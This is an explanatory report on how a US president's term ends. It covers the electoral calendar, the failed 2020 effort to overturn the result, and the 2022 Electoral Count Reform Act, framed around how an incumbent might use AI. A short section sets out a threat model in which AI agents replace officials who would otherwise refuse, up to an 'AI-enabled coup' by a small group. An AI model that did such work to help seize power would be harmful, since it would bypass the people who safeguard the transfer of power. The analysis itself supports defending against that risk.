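# Elections, term limits and peaceful transfer of power as checks on a US president using AI

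## How a US president's time in office ends

A US president serves a four-year term, which ends at noon on January 20 of the year after a presidential election. In November, voters choose 538 electors, whose votes formally decide the presidency, and a candidate normally needs 270 of those votes to win. State and local officials run the November election and declare its result, the electors vote in December, and Congress counts their votes in January. The sitting president (the incumbent) may be a candidate but has almost no official role in this process. Under the Twenty-Second Amendment, nobody may be elected president more than twice, so an incumbent in a second term has to leave when that term ends.

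### The calendar

The steps in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Session of Congress for Counting Electoral Votes for President* (2024), and the table applies the formulas in federal law to the next presidential election.

| Step | Date | Who acts | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters choose electors | November 7, 2028 | Voters, at polls that state and local officials run | 3 U.S.C. §1 |
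| Counties, then states, check and certify the count | Varies by state | Local and state election officials | State law |
| States name their electors | By December 13, 2028 | Governors | 3 U.S.C. §5 |
| Electors vote | December 19, 2028 | Electors, each group in its own state | 3 U.S.C. §7 |
| Congress counts the electors' votes | January 6, 2029 | House and Senate, with the vice president presiding | 3 U.S.C. §15 |
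| The term ends | Noon, January 20, 2029 | Nobody needs to act | Twentieth Amendment |

Election-night totals are unofficial. Local officials then hold a canvass to check that the final results include every valid ballot. According to the Election Assistance Commission's *Canvassing & Certifying an Election*, they decide whether to count provisional ballots (those of voters whose eligibility was in doubt at the polls) and determine what voters meant on badly marked ballots. The county, and then the state, certifies the result, officially declaring it final at its level. State law sets the deadlines, and the work typically takes several days or weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Results*. Most states also audit their voting equipment after an election, but according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Guide to Election Certification*, some do so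 only after they have certified the result.

The governor of each state, or the mayor in Washington, D.C., issues a certificate of ascertainment, which names the electors the voters have chosen and gives the vote totals. It is due six days before the electors meet. Each state's electors meet and vote in their own state, then sign six copies of the result. One copy goes to the president of the Senate, two to the state's chief election officer, two to the Archivist of the United States and one to a federal district judge.

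The Archivist, who heads the National Archives, is the only official in this sequence whom the president can dismiss, and the job is clerical. According to the National Archives' *Roles and Responsibilities in the Electoral College Process*, staff check that each certificate contains what the statute requires, and the Archivist accepts any that does. Losing or refusing a certificate on an incumbent's orders would achieve little, because the Senate receives its own copy and can get a duplicate from the state or the judge.

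On January 6 the vice president, as president of the Senate, opens the electoral vote certificates before both chambers, and appointed members of Congress read and count the votes. Vice presidents can have a large personal stake in the result. Richard Nixon announced his own defeat in 1961, and Al Gore did the same in 2001. After the incumbent president pressed his vice president to reject electors' votes in January 2021, Congress passed the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022, which limits the presiding officer to "solely ministerial duties" apart from a few listed tasks such as keeping order.

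Congress sets election dates by statute and has moved the January count of electoral votes several times, most recently in 2013. A president can veto a bill that changes these dates but cannot move a date alone or postpone the vote in an emergency. A state may extend its voting period after an "extraordinary and catastrophic" event, but only under a state law enacted before Election Day.

### Why the states run elections

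The framers of the Constitution spread the choice of a president across the states partly to keep it out of the sitting president's reach. Alexander Hamilton explained the reasoning in *The Federalist 68*, a newspaper essay published in March 1788 under the pen name Publius. No senator, representative or other federal officeholder may serve as an elector, which excludes people likely to be too devoted to the sitting president. Electors also serve only briefly and meet far apart. Hamilton wrote that corrupting so many people "requires time, as well as means".

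Electors have since become party loyalists, and states may punish or replace those who break their pledges, so their independent judgment is no longer much of a safeguard. But Hamilton's reasoning still applies to the county boards, clerks, secretaries of state and governors who settle the result today. An incumbent who wanted a different outcome would have to win over many of them, in several states, in under eleven weeks.

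Article II, section 1 of the Constitution lets each state's legislature decide how the state appoints its electors, and every state now does so by popular vote. Congress may set the time for choosing electors and the day on which they vote. It has used that power in the U.S. Code's *Time of appointing electors* (2023) to require states to appoint electors on election day under laws enacted beforehand. A legislature that dislikes the result therefore cannot lawfully switch to a new method afterwards.

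Article I, section 4, gives Congress much broader power to override state rules for congressional elections than it has for presidential ones. State legislatures set the times, places and manner of congressional elections, which Annenberg Classroom's *Article I, Section 4* explains as the power to decide how and when they run. But Congress may "make or alter" nearly all such rules. The University of Louisville's *On Elections*, summarising the Federalist essays, traces this override to a fear that ambitious people in the states might shut down the new government by calling no elections, leaving it with no Congress, laws or funds. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 22*, the final wording lets Congress write rules where a state fails or refuses to, and change existing state rules. Because presidential and congressional contests share ballots, voter rolls and machines, a federal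 law about one usually affects the other.

Neither clause gives the president a role. President Donald Trump nonetheless issued an executive order in March 2026, citing an "unavoidable duty" to prevent election fraud. It directed federal officials to compile lists of confirmed citizens for the states, and the Postal Service to deliver election mail only to people the states had identified as eligible voters. In June, Federal District Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts blocked the order in the states that had sued. Talwani held that the Constitution gives a president no "specific powers over elections" (Roll Call, *Judge blocks Trump order to restrict mail voting*, 2026).

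The Supreme Court partly lifted that ruling on August 24, voting 6 to 3 to let the administration go ahead with key parts of the order, reasoning that the lower courts had stepped in too early, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump to implement key parts of order*. But three weeks later the justices left in place an order by Talwani against the Postal Service's new rule. In its application, quoted in Roll Call's *Supreme Court blocks efforts to stop mail voting this fall* (2026), the administration argued that states have primary authority over elections but cannot choose to use the federal mail and then claim exemption from postal rules on envelopes and addressees. Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas would have let the rule proceed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the rule might be lawful, but that officials had no time to carry it out before the midterms. A separate application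 over the citizenship lists was still pending.

Nissenbaum (2026), in *Supreme Court deals fatal blow to Trump’s mail ballot restrictions for 2026*, noted that the August ruling leaves open whether such restrictions could be legal in a future election, but thought most of the justices seemed skeptical. In July, Lopez and Keith (2026), in *Courts have protected states' rights to manage elections, despite Trump's efforts*, had found federal courts largely willing to broaden the president's authority except over elections. The August ruling makes that exception look a little less solid. A president who tries to write election rules directly will probably lose in court, but has a better argument when working through an agency that has its own statutory powers over the mail or federal data.

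### If nobody has won by January 20

A disputed election result does not extend a president's term. Under the Twentieth Amendment, the terms of the president and vice president end "at noon on the 20th day of January" (GPO, *Twentieth Amendment*, 2002). The amendment has no exception for an unfinished count, and the term ends whether or not anyone concedes or signs anything.

If no candidate has a majority of electors, the newly elected House chooses the president in a contingent election. Each state's delegation casts one vote for one of the top three candidates, and a candidate needs 26 votes to win. The Senate chooses the vice president from the top two. The House has picked a president under these rules only once, in 1825, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contingent Election of the President and Vice President by Congress* (2016). In 1801, under an earlier version of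 the rules, the House took 36 ballots over a week to elect Thomas Jefferson. If the House were still deadlocked on January 20 today, the vice president-elect would act as president until the House chose one.

If there is no vice president-elect either, the Speaker of the House resigns from the House and acts as president under the U.S. Code's *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President* (2024). The president pro tempore, the senator who presides when the vice president is absent, is next in line, followed by the Cabinet in a fixed order starting with the secretary of state. Whoever steps in serves only until a president or vice president qualifies. The new House elects its Speaker in early January, so the previous November's House elections could decide who acts as president during a deadlock.

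That line of succession includes the outgoing president's appointees, though not the outgoing president. If the House had no Speaker and the Senate no president pro tempore, a secretary of state whom the outgoing president had appointed could become acting president. This is a narrow possibility, because both posts would have to be vacant at once, and a Speaker whom the House elected later could displace the secretary.

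### Three ways an incumbent could stay

A president might try to keep power by winning an unfair election, by getting a lost election overturned, or by staying in office after the term ends. Each method would require help from different people.

Winning an unfair election means rigging it before or during the vote, for instance by striking eligible opposition voters from the rolls, making ballots harder to get or frightening voters away from the polls. Governors can then certify the results, electors can vote and Congress can count the electoral votes without any of them acting improperly. This is the hardest of the three to identify because people disagree about what counts as rigging. The administration defends citizenship lists and limits on mail ballots as protection against fraud, while the states that sued over them warned that federal errors would prevent lawful voters from voting.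 An incumbent who has already won twice would still be barred from being elected again, but could use an unfair election to install an ally.

An incumbent who has lost can try to have the result overturned in the weeks before Congress counts the electoral votes. Doing so needs officials who refuse to certify the result, a rival set of electors that someone in authority will accept, or majorities in both chambers willing to reject a state's votes. The attempt to overturn the 2020 result left a detailed record of who was asked to help in this way and who refused.

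A president who ignored the end of the term would be carrying on after noon on January 20 without any legal claim to the office. No president has tried this. The Twentieth Amendment ends the term, but that has practical effect only if soldiers, Secret Service agents, Treasury staff and other civil servants stop obeying the old president and start obeying the new one.

### Three kinds of software called AI

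People who argue about AI and elections often use "AI" to refer to record-matching software, generative models and AI agents. These do different jobs, and the evidence about them varies widely in quality.

Record-matching software compares two databases, such as a voter roll and an immigration file, and flags entries that seem to belong to the same person. It can use fixed rules about names and birth dates, without machine learning. Its typical error is a false match, which wrongly links two people's records and can happen when they share a name and birthday. Missing or outdated records also cause problems. Talwani described the citizenship lists in the March 2026 order, which depend on this kind of data work, as "necessarily incomplete". Election offices used such software long before recent AI systems existed, and harm it does to voters is not evidence of what those newer systems can do.

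Generative models produce text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. An incumbent could use them to write messages for particular groups of voters, fake a recording of an election worker destroying ballots, or draft thousands of legal complaints. People could do all of this before, but at greater cost.

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent can search files, write and run a program, send messages and choose its next step based on the results. Agents are most relevant to Hamilton's point about time and means, because they might do work for which an incumbent would otherwise need willing officials. The extreme case, which remains a forecast, is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by using AI for work that once needed many people's cooperation.

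A US president leaves office because many officials, most of whom do not answer to the White House, each do a small job by a fixed date. AI could help an incumbent get past these officials and deadlines by reducing the number of people whose help the incumbent needs, speeding up work that used to take too long, or giving officials a pretext to go along. It helps much less where the law requires a particular person to act. A forged certificate of ascertainment, however convincing, lacks the governor's authority, and the governor can disown it the same day. Judging how much protection the officials and dates still give requires examining each step separately and distinguishing what AI has done from what ordinary software has done and what people only predict.

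## The 2020 attempt to stay in office and what stopped it

President Donald Trump lost the election of November 3, 2020 to Joe Biden by 306 electors to 232, and spent the next nine weeks trying to overturn the result. He and his allies sought help from the courts, state officials, the Justice Department and the vice president. On January 6, 2021, a crowd of his supporters attacked the Capitol while Congress was counting the votes. Nearly every step of the plan required the agreement of someone with legal authority, and that person refused.

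The fullest account is the *Executive Summary* of the House January 6 Select Committee's final report, published in December 2022. The committee consisted of seven Democrats and two Republican critics of Trump, so its judgments about his motives are those of opponents. But most witnesses at its hearings were Republicans, including two of Trump's attorneys general, his former White House counsel and his campaign manager, and much of the evidence is their testimony.

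### The lawsuits

Before the vote, Trump's advisers warned that he might lead on election night and then fall behind, because some states count mail ballots late and Democrats use them more. Trump declared victory that night anyway. By November 7, his campaign manager, Bill Stepien, had put Trump's chances of winning at 5 or perhaps 10 percent, and even that depended on recounts and realistic legal challenges.

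Going to court was lawful, and Vice President Mike Pence later said the campaign "had every right" to have its claims examined there. To win, the campaign had to persuade judges in several states to throw out large numbers of ballots or set aside the result. More than 60 federal and state courts ruled against Trump and his supporters, and all but one of the lawsuits failed, according to Lawfare. Trump had appointed eleven of the judges who ruled against him. One of them, Stephanos Bibas of the Third Circuit appeals court, wrote, "Charges require specific allegations and then proof. We have neither here."

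A group of prominent Republicans reviewed every case in six closely fought states and found that judges had dismissed 30 of them after an evidentiary hearing. Some of Trump's supporters say that judges rejected the cases on technicalities without looking at the evidence, which is wrong about at least those 30.

The campaign also lost most of the outside law firms it had lined up. They withdrew because they were uncomfortable with the public claims of Rudy Giuliani, who had taken over the legal team. A New York court later suspended his law license for false statements to courts, legislators and the public. In mid-December the Supreme Court rejected a suit by Texas that Trump supported, and on December 14 the electors voted. William Barr, then attorney general, considered that "the end of the matter".

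### Pressure on state and local officials

On January 2, Trump phoned Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, whose office had already confirmed Biden's win with a hand count. Trump told him close to 5,000 dead people had voted. Raffensperger replied that the number was two. According to the House January 6 Select Committee, Trump then said all he wanted was to "find 11,780 votes", one more than Biden's margin in the state. He also warned Raffensperger and his lawyer that they faced a "big risk" of criminal liability if they did not report the supposed fraud.

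On the call, Trump argued that thousands of ineligible people had voted, so finding their ballots would only correct the count. David Carter, a federal judge who later reviewed the evidence, thought the repeated requests showed that the aim was "not to investigate fraud, but to win the election". Raffensperger refused and told Trump that his data were wrong.

The plan also called for state legislators to replace Biden's electors with Trump's. Trump and Giuliani asked Rusty Bowers, the Republican speaker of the Arizona House, to help with this in a series of conversations in November and December. Bowers kept asking for proof, and Giuliani eventually told him, "we've got lots of theories, we just don't have the evidence". Bowers said that helping them would break his oath.

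Trump invited Michigan's two Republican legislative leaders, Mike Shirkey and Lee Chatfield, to the White House on November 20. They said afterwards they had seen nothing that would change the outcome and would follow the normal process for electors. Trump or his team later tweeted Shirkey's personal phone number, and Shirkey received nearly 4,000 text messages. Even a cooperative leader would have needed a majority of legislators, and the committee found no sign that one existed in any state by January 6.

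Local election workers, who had no power to change the result, received some of the harshest treatment. A young technician in Gwinnett County, Georgia, received death threats after moving a report from one computer to another. Giuliani accused Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss, who had counted ballots in Atlanta, of passing computer drives between them, but the object in the video was a ginger mint. Freeman left home on the FBI's advice and stayed away for months. The footage behind many of the Atlanta claims came from an ordinary security camera, and it was persuasive without AI. Raffensperger complained that Giuliani's people had "sliced and diced" it.

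### The Justice Department

A finding of fraud by the Justice Department would have given reluctant legislators a reason to act. Attorney General William Barr refused to make one, and on December 1 he said publicly that the department had not seen fraud on a scale that could have changed the result. He announced his resignation later that month, and his deputy, Jeffrey Rosen, became acting attorney general.

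Trump then called or met Rosen almost every day. On December 27, Rosen's deputy, Richard Donoghue, wrote down Trump's request to them: "Just say the election was corrupt and leave the rest to me". They declined. The next day Jeffrey Clark, another official in the department, drafted a letter telling Georgia's legislature that investigators had "identified significant concerns" about the election and recommending a special session. Clark meant it to be the first of several such letters to states Biden had won. The department's investigators had found no such concerns, and Rosen and Donoghue refused to sign the letter.

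Trump offered Rosen's job to Clark. By January 3, White House documents already described Clark as acting attorney general. Rosen's staff phoned the department's assistant attorneys general, who agreed almost at once to resign if Trump removed Rosen. In an Oval Office meeting that day, Donoghue told Trump that he would lose the department's entire leadership, all of whom he had picked, and perhaps hundreds of other staff within 48 hours. Steven Engel, head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, said Clark would be left alone with "a hostile building" and that "nothing would get done". Trump withdrew the offer.

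*In Their Own Words* (2021), a report by Republican staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee, argues that Trump did not use the Justice Department to overturn the election and that his concerns centered on "legitimate complaints". Trump did keep Rosen, and the letter never went out, but he decided against appointing Clark only after hearing how many people would resign. According to the House committee, he told Clark that the appointment was "not going to be worth the breakage".

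### The draft order on voting machines

The House committee also obtained a draft executive order that would have directed the Pentagon to seize state voting machines, Common Dreams reported. Trump never issued the order, which required his signature and then a military willing to carry it out.

At a meeting on December 18, White House lawyers opposed a related idea, making Sidney Powell, a lawyer who had promoted claims about the machines, a special counsel for election matters. White House Counsel Pat Cipollone told the group that he had seen no evidence of massive fraud. Someone in the Oval Office phoned Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, to ask about fraud or foreign interference in the machines, and he said there was no evidence of either. Because the order went no further, nobody knows how the Pentagon would have responded.

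### The alternate electors

Two Trump lawyers, Jim Troupis and Kenneth Chesebro, came up with a plan for rival electors within days of the election, according to Georgetown Law. On December 14, as Biden's electors were voting, Republicans in seven states Biden had won met and signed certificates giving their states' votes to Trump. The White House knew about the plan. When a former legislator texted Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, to recommend it, Meadows replied "We are", according to Just Security. Trump personally asked the Republican National Committee to help.

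Critics call these people fake electors. Defenders call them a backup in case a court later decided that Trump had won, and several of the signers believed this. The chairman of Wisconsin's Republican Party testified that he had been told the votes would count only if a court ruled in Trump's favor. But the litigation was over in nearly all seven states by the time they signed, and Trump's team used the certificates without any such ruling. Five of the seven sets of certificates described their signers as "duly elected". Justin Clark, the campaign's deputy manager, withdrew from the effort, and the campaign's general counsel considered the votes invalid without a certificate of ascertainment from the state.

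The campaign could find people willing to sign, but it needed a court, a governor, a legislature or the vice president to give the certificates legal force, and none did. When Wisconsin's certificates went astray in the mail, the campaign flew them to Washington. The offices of two Republican members of Congress tried to deliver them to Pence, but his aide would not take them. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, agreed with Pence's lawyer that none of the slates qualified.

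### The vice president

That left Pence, who would preside over the count. John Eastman, a law professor advising Trump, proposed in memos that Pence refuse to count the votes of seven states. In a milder version, Pence would pause the count for ten days and send the dispute back to the state legislatures. The proposals relied on a small ambiguity in the Twelfth Amendment. The president of the Senate opens the certificates "and the votes shall then be counted", but the amendment doesn't specify who counts them. Eastman had himself rejected this reading of the amendment before the election.

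Pence's lawyer, Greg Jacob, objected that a ten-day pause would break the statutory limits on recesses, and that rejecting votes outright would deny members of Congress the debate they were entitled to. Eastman conceded that his proposal violated several provisions of the law and would lose 9-0 at the Supreme Court. He also did not think Al Gore had such a power as vice president in 2001. When Jacob later asked whether Trump knew that the vice president could not decide alone, Eastman replied that Trump had "been so advised".

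Trump nonetheless pressed Pence in person on January 4 and by phone on the morning of January 6. On the night of January 5, he falsely claimed in a statement that the two were "in total agreement" that Pence had the power to act. Pence refused throughout. In a 2022 ruling on whether Eastman had to give his emails to Congress, Carter called the campaign "a coup in search of a legal theory". He found it more likely than not that Trump had committed crimes, a civil standard that falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

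### The attack of January 6

On December 19, Trump had urged supporters to come to Washington for the day of the count, promising that it would be "wild". Members of two far-right groups, the Oath Keepers and the Proud Boys, began planning to stop the count. Police and intelligence agencies received repeated warnings that the Capitol was a target. Hope Hicks, a White House adviser, wrote that she had suggested several times that Trump call in advance for a peaceful day. He didn't do so, though on the day of the count he told the crowd to march "peacefully and patriotically". He also told them repeatedly that Pence could still hand him the election.

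Rioters were already at the Capitol when Trump tweeted at 2:24 p.m. that Pence had lacked courage. The crowd surged almost immediately. A minute later the Secret Service moved Pence and his family out of his office near the Senate chamber, and they passed within about 40 feet of the mob. Mediaite's *Jan. 6 Committee Releases Final Report* reports that four people died during the riot and a police officer died a day later.

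The attack delayed the count by several hours but did not stop it, because members of Congress returned to the chamber that night to finish. Pence announced 306 votes for Biden and 232 for Trump, as shown by a video included in a hearing transcript (CNN, 2022).

| Step | Whose help it needed | Response | Could Trump remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Judges in several states | More than 60 courts ruled against Trump and his supporters | No |
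| "Find" votes in Georgia | The secretary of state | Refused | No |
| Replace electors | Legislative majorities in several states | Leaders in Arizona and Michigan refused, and no majority formed | No |
| Declare the election suspect | The acting attorney general and his deputy | Refused, with senior colleagues ready to resign | Yes |
| Seize voting machines | The Pentagon | Never asked, because Trump did not issue the order | Yes, its civilian leaders |
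| Alternate electors | A court, governor, legislature or vice president to accept them | Republicans signed in seven states, but nobody with authority accepted the votes | No |
| Reject or delay votes | The vice president | Refused | No |
| Attack on the Capitol | Congress, by abandoning the count | Resumed and finished that night | No |

### Prosecutions and pardons

A federal grand jury charged Trump with four felonies in August 2023, on evidence gathered by Special Counsel Jack Smith. The Supreme Court then held that presidents have immunity for some official acts, including Trump's discussions with Justice Department officials. The Criminal Law Library Blog's *Introduction to Volume one of the Department of Justice Report* recounts that Smith obtained a revised indictment. He dropped the case after Trump won the 2024 election, because the department does not prosecute a sitting president.

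The Justice Department released Smith's 137-page report on January 14, 2025 (McBrien, 2025, *Justice Dept. Releases First Volume of Special Counsel Smith’s Final Report*). It covers many of the same events as the House committee's report, including the pressure on state officials, the elector slates and the pressure on Pence. Smith wrote that the admissible evidence, which no jury ever heard, was "sufficient to obtain and sustain a conviction at trial" (quoted in Salon, 2025). Trump argued that Smith's appointment was unlawful and called him a "lamebrain prosecutor" who could not get the case tried before the election (WHYY, *Special counsel Jack Smith says evidence against Trump was enough to convict*).

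On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump granted clemency to roughly 1,500 people charged over the attack. He pardoned most of those convicted, commuted 14 sentences and ordered the department to drop the remaining cases. Those he freed included Stewart Rhodes, the founder of the Oath Keepers, whom a jury had convicted of seditious conspiracy. In his proclamation, Trump called the prosecutions "a grave national injustice". In November 2025 he also pardoned people involved in the wider effort to overturn the result, although Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service noted that the pardons protect them only from federal charges.

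State prosecutors brought cases over the alternate electors in five states, and four of the five have collapsed. Courts dismissed the Michigan and Georgia cases. In August 2026 a Nevada judge, Mary Kay Holthus, threw out the charges against six Republicans, according to ABC News' *Judge drops Nevada case against electors accused of forging certificate* (2026). She found too little evidence that they had meant to deceive anyone, since they had signed their certificate openly and broadcast the ceremony online. The state attorney general's office planned to appeal.

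Arizona's case failed on procedure. A judge sent the indictment of 18 people back to the grand jury because prosecutors had not given jurors a copy of the 1887 law on counting electors' votes, as Gomez (2026) explained in *Mayes will go back to the grand jury after Arizona Supreme Court*. Attorney General Kris Mayes dropped the charges in June 2026 but promised to seek a new indictment. Riley (2026) reported in *Arizona's 'fake electors' seek to block future prosecution* that by October the former defendants were asking an appeals court to stop her.

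Only Wisconsin's prosecution was still going in August. Wisconsin Watch (2026) reported in June that Troupis, Chesebro and Mike Roman, a former Trump aide, each face 11 felony charges there, and that the case was still in its preliminary stages two years after prosecutors filed it. All three have pleaded not guilty. Troupis and Chesebro had earlier agreed in a civil settlement never to take part in a similar scheme again.

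These cases do little to deter anyone whom a future incumbent asks for help. Defendants have spent years in litigation, and many of the Capitol rioters went to prison. But a president can pardon federal crimes, and state prosecutors have struggled to show that signing an unauthorized certificate in public is fraud.

### Did institutions or individuals stop it?

One common explanation for the attempt's failure is that institutions stopped it, because judges demanded evidence, state officials had fixed legal duties and Congress finished its count. The other is that a few people, most of them Republicans, stopped it, and that it might have worked with others in their posts. Barr came close to the second view. If his department had refused to look into the fraud claims until Biden was in office, he told the House committee, "I'm not sure we would've had a transition at all."

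Trump could dismiss the leaders of the Justice Department, the White House lawyers and the secretary of defense, but not judges, Georgia's secretary of state, state legislators, members of Congress or the vice president. Changing an elector's vote, or keeping it from being counted, required action by someone he could not dismiss. Clark's letter would only have recommended that Georgia's legislators meet. Even if Trump had put Clark in charge of the Justice Department and Clark had sent the letter, the legislators would still have needed a majority to replace the electors.

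Trump also needed to overturn the results in several states, which no single state official could do. If Raffensperger had given in, Biden would have lost Georgia's 16 electors and still had 290, 20 more than he needed. Trump would have had to take Arizona and Wisconsin as well just to reach a tie at 269, which would have sent the choice to the House in a contingent election. On this evidence, the institutional reading is stronger for the states and the courts.

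The vice president is a weaker safeguard. A president cannot fire a vice president, but a presidential candidate chooses a running mate, and an incumbent who expected a dispute could choose someone more compliant than Pence. Eastman's plan would probably have failed in court even with Pence's help, as Eastman admitted, but it could have left the country without an agreed winner days before the term ended. The 2022 law has since limited the vice president's ability to try this. State officials are not a permanent safeguard either, because voters can replace them before the next presidential election.

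The events at the Justice Department best support the view that individuals stopped the attempt. Trump had the power to replace Rosen and nearly did. He stopped because so many officials were ready to resign together, and because he believed Clark could get nothing done without them. The threat of mass resignation depends on a president needing the staff, and capable AI agents might reduce that need. An incumbent who filled these jobs with more willing people a year or two before the election might also never face such a threat.

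## Certifying and counting the presidential vote under the 2022 law

John Eastman and Kenneth Chesebro based their plans for January 6, 2021 on weak points in the Electoral Count Act of 1887, which then governed disputes over electors. Congress rewrote that law in December 2022 as the Electoral Count Reform Act (ECRA). Governors now have a firm deadline for naming electors, candidates have a fast route to federal court, and members of Congress need far more support to object to a state's votes. But majorities in the House and Senate still make the final decision on January 6, and Congress cannot repair some kinds of misconduct by a governor.

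### Naming the electors

Under the old law, a state legislature could appoint electors itself after Election Day if the state had "failed to make a choice". Legislators who disliked a result could have tried to claim that a disputed election had failed. In *The Constitutional Underpinnings of the ECRA* (2024), Larry Schwartztol, a Harvard law professor who worked in the Biden White House, lists the repeal of that provision among the 2022 law's main changes.

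The remaining exception lets a state extend voting after an "extraordinary and catastrophic" event. The U.S. Code's *Presidential Elections and Vacancies* (2022), which contains the text of the ECRA, does not define such an event, so a state that extended voting after a cyberattack on its polling places, for example, might have to defend the decision in court. The exception is still much narrower than the one it replaced, since it only gives voters more time and does not let anyone else choose the electors.

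The governor, or another executive officer if state law assigns the job to one, must issue the certificate of ascertainment at least six days before the electors meet. The certificate must follow state laws passed before Election Day, carry the state seal and include at least one security feature. Congress must then treat it as conclusive about who the state's electors are. If a state or federal court orders a new certificate before the electors meet, the new one replaces any earlier version.

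The 1887 law encouraged states to settle their disputes at least six days before the electors met, but did not require it. If a state did so, Congress was meant to accept the outcome. *Administering Presidential Elections and Counting Electoral Votes After Trump v. Anderson* (2025), by Notre Dame law professor Derek Muller, describes the consequences. In December 2020, Chesebro wanted at least one lawsuit "pending, on January 6, in each of the six States" that Trump's lawyers were contesting, so that the result would still look open. Under the 2022 law, a pending lawsuit no longer has that effect, because the certificate is conclusive unless a court has ordered a timely change.

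The firm deadline may prevent a state from correcting its result. In 1960 Hawaii first certified Richard Nixon's electors, and then a recount that ended in late December gave the state to John F. Kennedy. Hawaii's corrected certificate was dated January 4. Nixon, presiding over the count as vice president, suggested accepting Kennedy's votes, and nobody objected, according to the Congressional Research Service. Kennedy had won the election even without Hawaii. Under the ECRA, such a correction would probably come too late, even if a court ordered it.

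If a governor misses the deadline or certifies the wrong electors, the candidate harmed can sue. State courts can issue a writ of mandamus, which orders an official to carry out a clear legal duty. For claims under federal law, the ECRA provides a three-judge panel, with two judges from the regional appeals court and one from the federal trial court. The losing side can go straight to the Supreme Court. The timetable is meant to produce a final order by the day before the electors vote, which would leave the courts five days if the dispute began at the certificate deadline.

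Only an "aggrieved candidate" for president or vice president may use this fast track. Muller reads the phrase as excluding minor candidates who could not have won the state. The panel also hears only the kinds of claim that federal law already allowed. Susan Collins, the Republican senator who led the drafting with Joe Manchin, told the Senate that the bill "does not create a new cause of action". A candidate could argue that a governor who manipulated the certificate had violated the constitutional guarantee of due process, but a federal court probably could not order a governor simply to obey state law. Muller defends the narrow design, arguing that untested kinds of lawsuit could destabilize a close election. As of December 10, 2024, a day before that year's deadline for certificates, nobody had used the panel.

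### Counting the votes in Congress

The ECRA limits the vice president to ministerial duties during the count and denies the office any power to "solely determine, accept, reject, or otherwise adjudicate" disputes over electors. Congress can count only the votes of electors named in a valid certificate of ascertainment, which rules out alternate slates like those of 2020.

While Congress was considering the bill, the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe and several co-authors asked it to add that the vice president may not delay the count. Ned Foley, an election-law scholar, and a co-author replied that the 1887 law already prohibited this. The 1887 law's limits on recesses are still in force. When the chambers separate to debate an objection, either may recess only until 10 a.m. the next day, or 10 a.m. Monday if the next day is a Sunday. If the count is unfinished by the fifth day after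 it began, neither chamber may recess again.

An objection to a state's votes must be in writing and signed by one-fifth of the members of each chamber. That means 20 senators and 87 representatives when all seats are filled, whereas before 2022 one of each was enough. Members may object only on the grounds that the state's electors "were not lawfully certified" or that an elector's vote "has not been regularly given". The House and Senate then debate separately for up to two hours per state, and each member may speak once, for up to five minutes. Congress counts the votes unless a majority in each chamber sustains the objection.

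On January 6, 2021, Republicans made two valid objections, one to Arizona's electoral votes and one to Pennsylvania's. Neither had enough signatures in either chamber to meet the threshold later set by the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022.

| | Arizona | Pennsylvania | Needed under the ECRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives who signed | 59, plus one added later | 78 | 87 |
| Senators who signed | 8 | 1 | 20 |
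| House vote on sustaining it | 121 to 303 | 138 to 282 | Majority |
| Senate vote on sustaining it | 6 to 93 | 7 to 92 | Majority |

Had the 2022 law applied in January 2021, the main obstacle to an objection would have been getting signatures from 20 senators. More than 87 representatives voted for each objection, so organizers could probably have collected the 87 signatures needed in the House. But only 13 senators had announced before the riot that they would object, and no more than seven voted to sustain either objection.

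The thresholds would also have blocked the Democrats' 2005 objection to Ohio's votes, which 31 representatives and one senator supported. They might not have blocked a 1969 challenge to a North Carolina elector who had switched from Nixon to George Wallace. The challenge failed, but 170 representatives and 33 senators voted for it. The thresholds filter out objections that only a small group supports. Each major party normally has well over a fifth of both chambers, so a united party could easily meet them, but its objection would still need majorities in both chambers to succeed.

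Congress first counted the presidential vote under the ECRA in January 2025. Vice President Kamala Harris announced her own defeat by 312 electoral votes to 226, and for the first time since January 2013, no member of Congress objected. The margin was clear and Harris accepted the result, so nobody had reason to test the law's weaker points.

### How the choice of objection can change the winner

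The two grounds for objecting have different effects on the number of electors a candidate needs to win. Suppose candidate A has 276 electors, including 19 from one state, and candidate B has 262. B's party holds majorities in both chambers and votes to reject that state's electors.

| | No objection | Electors "not lawfully certified" | Votes not "regularly given" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's votes | 276 | 257 | 257 |
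| B's votes | 262 | 262 | 262 |
| Total electors | 538 | 519 | 538 |
| Needed to win | 270 | 260 | 270 |
| Result | A wins | B wins | The House chooses |

If Congress decides that the 19 electors were not lawfully certified, it treats the state as having failed to appoint them and subtracts them from the national total. The total falls to 519, a majority is 260, and B wins with 262. If Congress decides that their votes were not regularly given, the 19 electors are still validly appointed, so the total stays at 538. Nobody reaches 270, and the House chooses the president in a contingent election.

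In December 2024, the lawyers Evan Davis and David Schulte urged Congress in *The Hill* to reject every vote for Trump as not "regularly given". They argued that he was disqualified under the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars from office people who broke an oath to the Constitution by engaging in insurrection, and wrongly concluded that Harris would then win. Tillman, in *Misconstruing the Electoral Count Act*, replied that Harris would still have had 226 of 538 votes, 44 short of a majority. The House would have chosen the president, and Republicans controlled 29 of its 50 state delegations. Muller also thinks that excluding a winning candidate would send the election to the House, not make the runner-up president. He urges Congress not to exclude anyone in a contentious case unless it has set a clear rule well before the election.

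In a contingent election, California's 52 representatives together cast one vote, the same as Wyoming's single representative. A party can therefore hold a House majority without controlling the 26 delegations it needs, or control 26 delegations without a majority. A party with both chambers and 26 delegations could make its candidate president on either ground in the example above. A party with both chambers but fewer delegations would have a strong reason to call the electors unlawfully certified, whatever the facts. Because the Senate picks the vice president, the president and vice president could come from different parties.

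### Late and false certificates

A governor has considerable power in a close election because the national total of electors also falls when a state has no valid certificate. If the governor of A's 19-elector state refused to issue one and no court acted in time, B would win with 262 of 519 electors, without any objection or vote in Congress.

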